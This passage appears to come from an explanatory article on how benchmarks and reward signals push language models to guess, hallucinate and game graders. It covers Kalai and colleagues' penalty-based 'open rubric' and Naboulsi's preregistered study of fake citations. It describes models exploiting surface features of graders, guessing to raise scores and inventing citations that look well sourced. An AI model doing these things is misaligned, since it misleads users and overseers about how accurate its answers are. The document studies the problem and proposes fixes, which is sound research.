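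A second model started with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher guides the student's own outputs. The search flagged only 1.7% of its responses, and regrading lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889. The comparison suggests that the answers a model imitates before reinforcement learning can influence which tricks it later exploits. The regraded scores still come from an LLM judge, so they may be too harsh or too lenient. Another limitation is that a developer can write the corrective instruction only after noticing the trick.

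Such surface features also include length, formatting and an authoritative tone. Wang and colleagues consider them the most common target of reward hacking, because a model can produce them more easily than it can improve its reasoning.

### When guessing pays

Some scores have the opposite fault and reward guessing. Under the precision reward from Chen and colleagues, before any relevance bonus, a response that makes no claims earns 0 and a response with a single true claim earns 0.5. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected reward of 0.05, which is more than the model would get by abstaining.

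Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks also reward guessing over abstaining. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of answering correctly, a guess earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above 0. Their proof assumes that every question has some response that earns the point. If a question has none, guessing and abstaining both earn 0, so abstaining still has no advantage.

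Kalai and colleagues found this kind of grading in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined. The exception, WildBench, uses a rubric that may rate an abstention below a fair answer containing hallucinations. They conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't help much as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing.

Their remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. The expected score of an answer is

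p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

Answering is better than abstaining if this is above 0, which means that

p > L ÷ (1 + L).

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set t = L ÷ (1 + L) and solve for L:

L = t ÷ (1 − t).

| Threshold t | Penalty L | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
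| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

Many exams already use such penalties. Kalai and colleagues mention Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. They propose also stating the confidence threshold in the question's instructions, so that the model can guess only when it is worthwhile. If the threshold is hidden, either a model that often abstains or one that usually guesses can score better, depending on the benchmark's penalty.

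In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call this an "open rubric". They also describe an equivalent version that gives a fraction t of a point for abstaining and nothing for an error. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns this second version into the first.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but got over three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by abstaining. When the models were given an open rubric, which stated how errors would be scored, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two. Its lower accuracy in the original test therefore came partly from not guessing.

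The second comparison used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. This reduced errors for every model, but it also reduced accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were right. A developer who selects methods by accuracy would reject this one even if users would benefit from it.

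### Objections to the penalty

The right threshold depends on the use. Inventing an expansion for an acronym does less harm than giving the wrong capacity limit for a lift, and Kalai and colleagues accept that any single number is somewhat arbitrary. The existing "net score" they discuss subtracts a point for each error, which sets the threshold at 50% for every question. Their open rubric lets a benchmark test several thresholds instead of settling on one.

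Three categories are also too few. A slightly wrong date and a dangerous instruction receive the same penalty, and a model gets no credit for hedging, leaving out a doubtful detail or asking a question. For Q3, "How long did Lunn keep the light?", the best response is to ask which Lunn. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error leaves out ambiguities that depend on what the user had in mind. For long answers, they suggest counting a response with any falsehood as an error, but admit that degrees of hallucination would be more natural.

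Penalties also make errors in the answer key more damaging. At a threshold of 0.9, a model that correctly answers "Tom Lunn" to Q5 loses nine points instead of failing to gain one. Suppose 7% of a benchmark's keys are wrong and a model assigns 95% probability to an answer. The answer's chance of matching the key is about 0.95 × 0.93, or 88%, which is below the threshold, so the model would score better by abstaining. A developer who trained on this score would teach the model to abstain on questions it can answer.

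A stated threshold helps only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 95% confident but right 60% of the time would answer at a threshold of 0.9 and lose three points per question on average. The score would reveal the overconfidence without correcting it. A model that abstains when the instructions mention a penalty may also still guess in ordinary conversation, where users rarely state one. Kalai and colleagues suggest comparing accuracy and error rates across several thresholds, which tests whether a model can adjust how often it abstains but not what it does when no threshold is stated.

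### Are fake citations reward hacking?

A made-up citation makes an answer look better supported, and a grader who doesn't look it up can't tell it is fake. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tests whether models invent citations because they can't recall real ones or because training has rewarded answers that look well sourced. Naboulsi registered the predictions and analysis plan before querying any model.

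The study has 900 questions on American federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. One third are about well-known works, one third are about real but obscure works with 2 to 49 citations, and one third ask for works that don't exist. A model is unlikely to recall either an obscure work or a nonexistent one, so if inability fully explains its behavior, it should behave similarly on both. If rewards matter, it might behave differently, because an honest answer can cite an obscure work but not a nonexistent one.

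The main sample has 12 open models, made up of three base models and three later versions of each from successive stages of further training. The first stage trains the model to imitate good answers, and the second trains it on preferences between answers. Each model answered every question under four different instructions. Programs looked up the citations, and an LLM judge with web search examined those the programs hadn't confirmed. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fake.

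Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise with each stage of training, and most steeply for obscure works. The estimated rate for obscure works rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final versions, but the rise was not significantly steeper than for well-known works. The odds ratio comparing the two slopes was 1.09 per stage (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21). After Naboulsi added three more models, the ratio was 0.93, which is in the opposite direction to the prediction.

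The first result was weak evidence against the prediction, because the 12-model design had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size at the usual 5% level. With 15 models the chance was 83%, so the second result is stronger evidence. Most of the rise came during the first stage, imitation, before any training on preferences, which doesn't fit well with the idea that preference rewards are the main cause.

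Nonexistent works differed from obscure ones in that fabrication rose less steeply for them than for well-known works, with an odds ratio of 0.70 per stage. By the study's original reasoning, this could be a sign of incentives. But fabrication about nonexistent works was high from the start and had less room to rise, and the study doesn't test which explanation is right.

Second, Naboulsi predicted that instructions to give at least two citations would increase fabrication more in models with further training than in base models.

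| Estimated share of answers with a fake citation | Base, no request | Base, citations requested | Further trained, no request | Further trained, citations requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 models | 9.0% | 0.8% | 34.2% | 73.7% |
| 15 models | 11.9% | 10.1% | 35.2% | 74.9% |

The citation request more than doubled fabrication in the further-trained models. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources had a much smaller effect. Fabrication was 28 percentage points higher with the citation request than with the length request, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

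The three original base models seldom cited anything, and an answer without citations can't contain a fake one, so their low rates don't show that they are more careful. A fourth base model, Qwen2.5 72B, cited heavily, and the request raised the share of its answers with a fake citation from 47.8% to 71.7%.

Part of the increase comes from the number of citations. If each citation independently has a 40% chance of being fake, an answer with two citations has a 64% chance of containing at least one fake. When Naboulsi adjusted the 15-model results for the number of citations, the odds ratio for the difference between the two kinds of model fell from 6.75 to 2.28. The adjusted figure doesn't isolate a separate tendency to fabricate, because the request also changes how many citations a model gives.

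Naboulsi also tested whether a careless grader would prefer the answers with more fabrication. The grader was a simple preference model that used four surface features of the citations and never checked whether they existed. It rated the final version of OLMo 2 above its base model in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure was 52%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. The grader was therefore responding to the number of citations, not to how convincing they looked. If its training labels only marked which answers came from further-trained models, as the description suggests, the result shows that those models cite more, but not that actual reward models favour them for it.

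The absolute rates are uncertain. On 150 citations that Naboulsi labelled by hand, the full pipeline found 78% of the fake ones, and 78% of the citations it called fake were fake. The judge also began to call more citations fake partway through the study, for unknown reasons, though Naboulsi found no sign that this affected the training stages differently. The originally registered analysis accepted every citation that the lookup programs had confirmed, but eight of 20 in a sample were not real. Correcting this raised the extra effect of a citation request on further-trained models from 33.5 to 47.8 points, so the effect is large in both analyses but its size depends on how citations are checked.

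Naboulsi concludes that fake citations may be reward hacking but that the study doesn't prove it. Further-trained models follow instructions more readily than base models. If asked for two sources when it can't look any up, a model may invent them to comply with the request, even if no reward ever favoured fake citations. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with different rewards, for example one based on the number of citations and one based on whether the citations exist.
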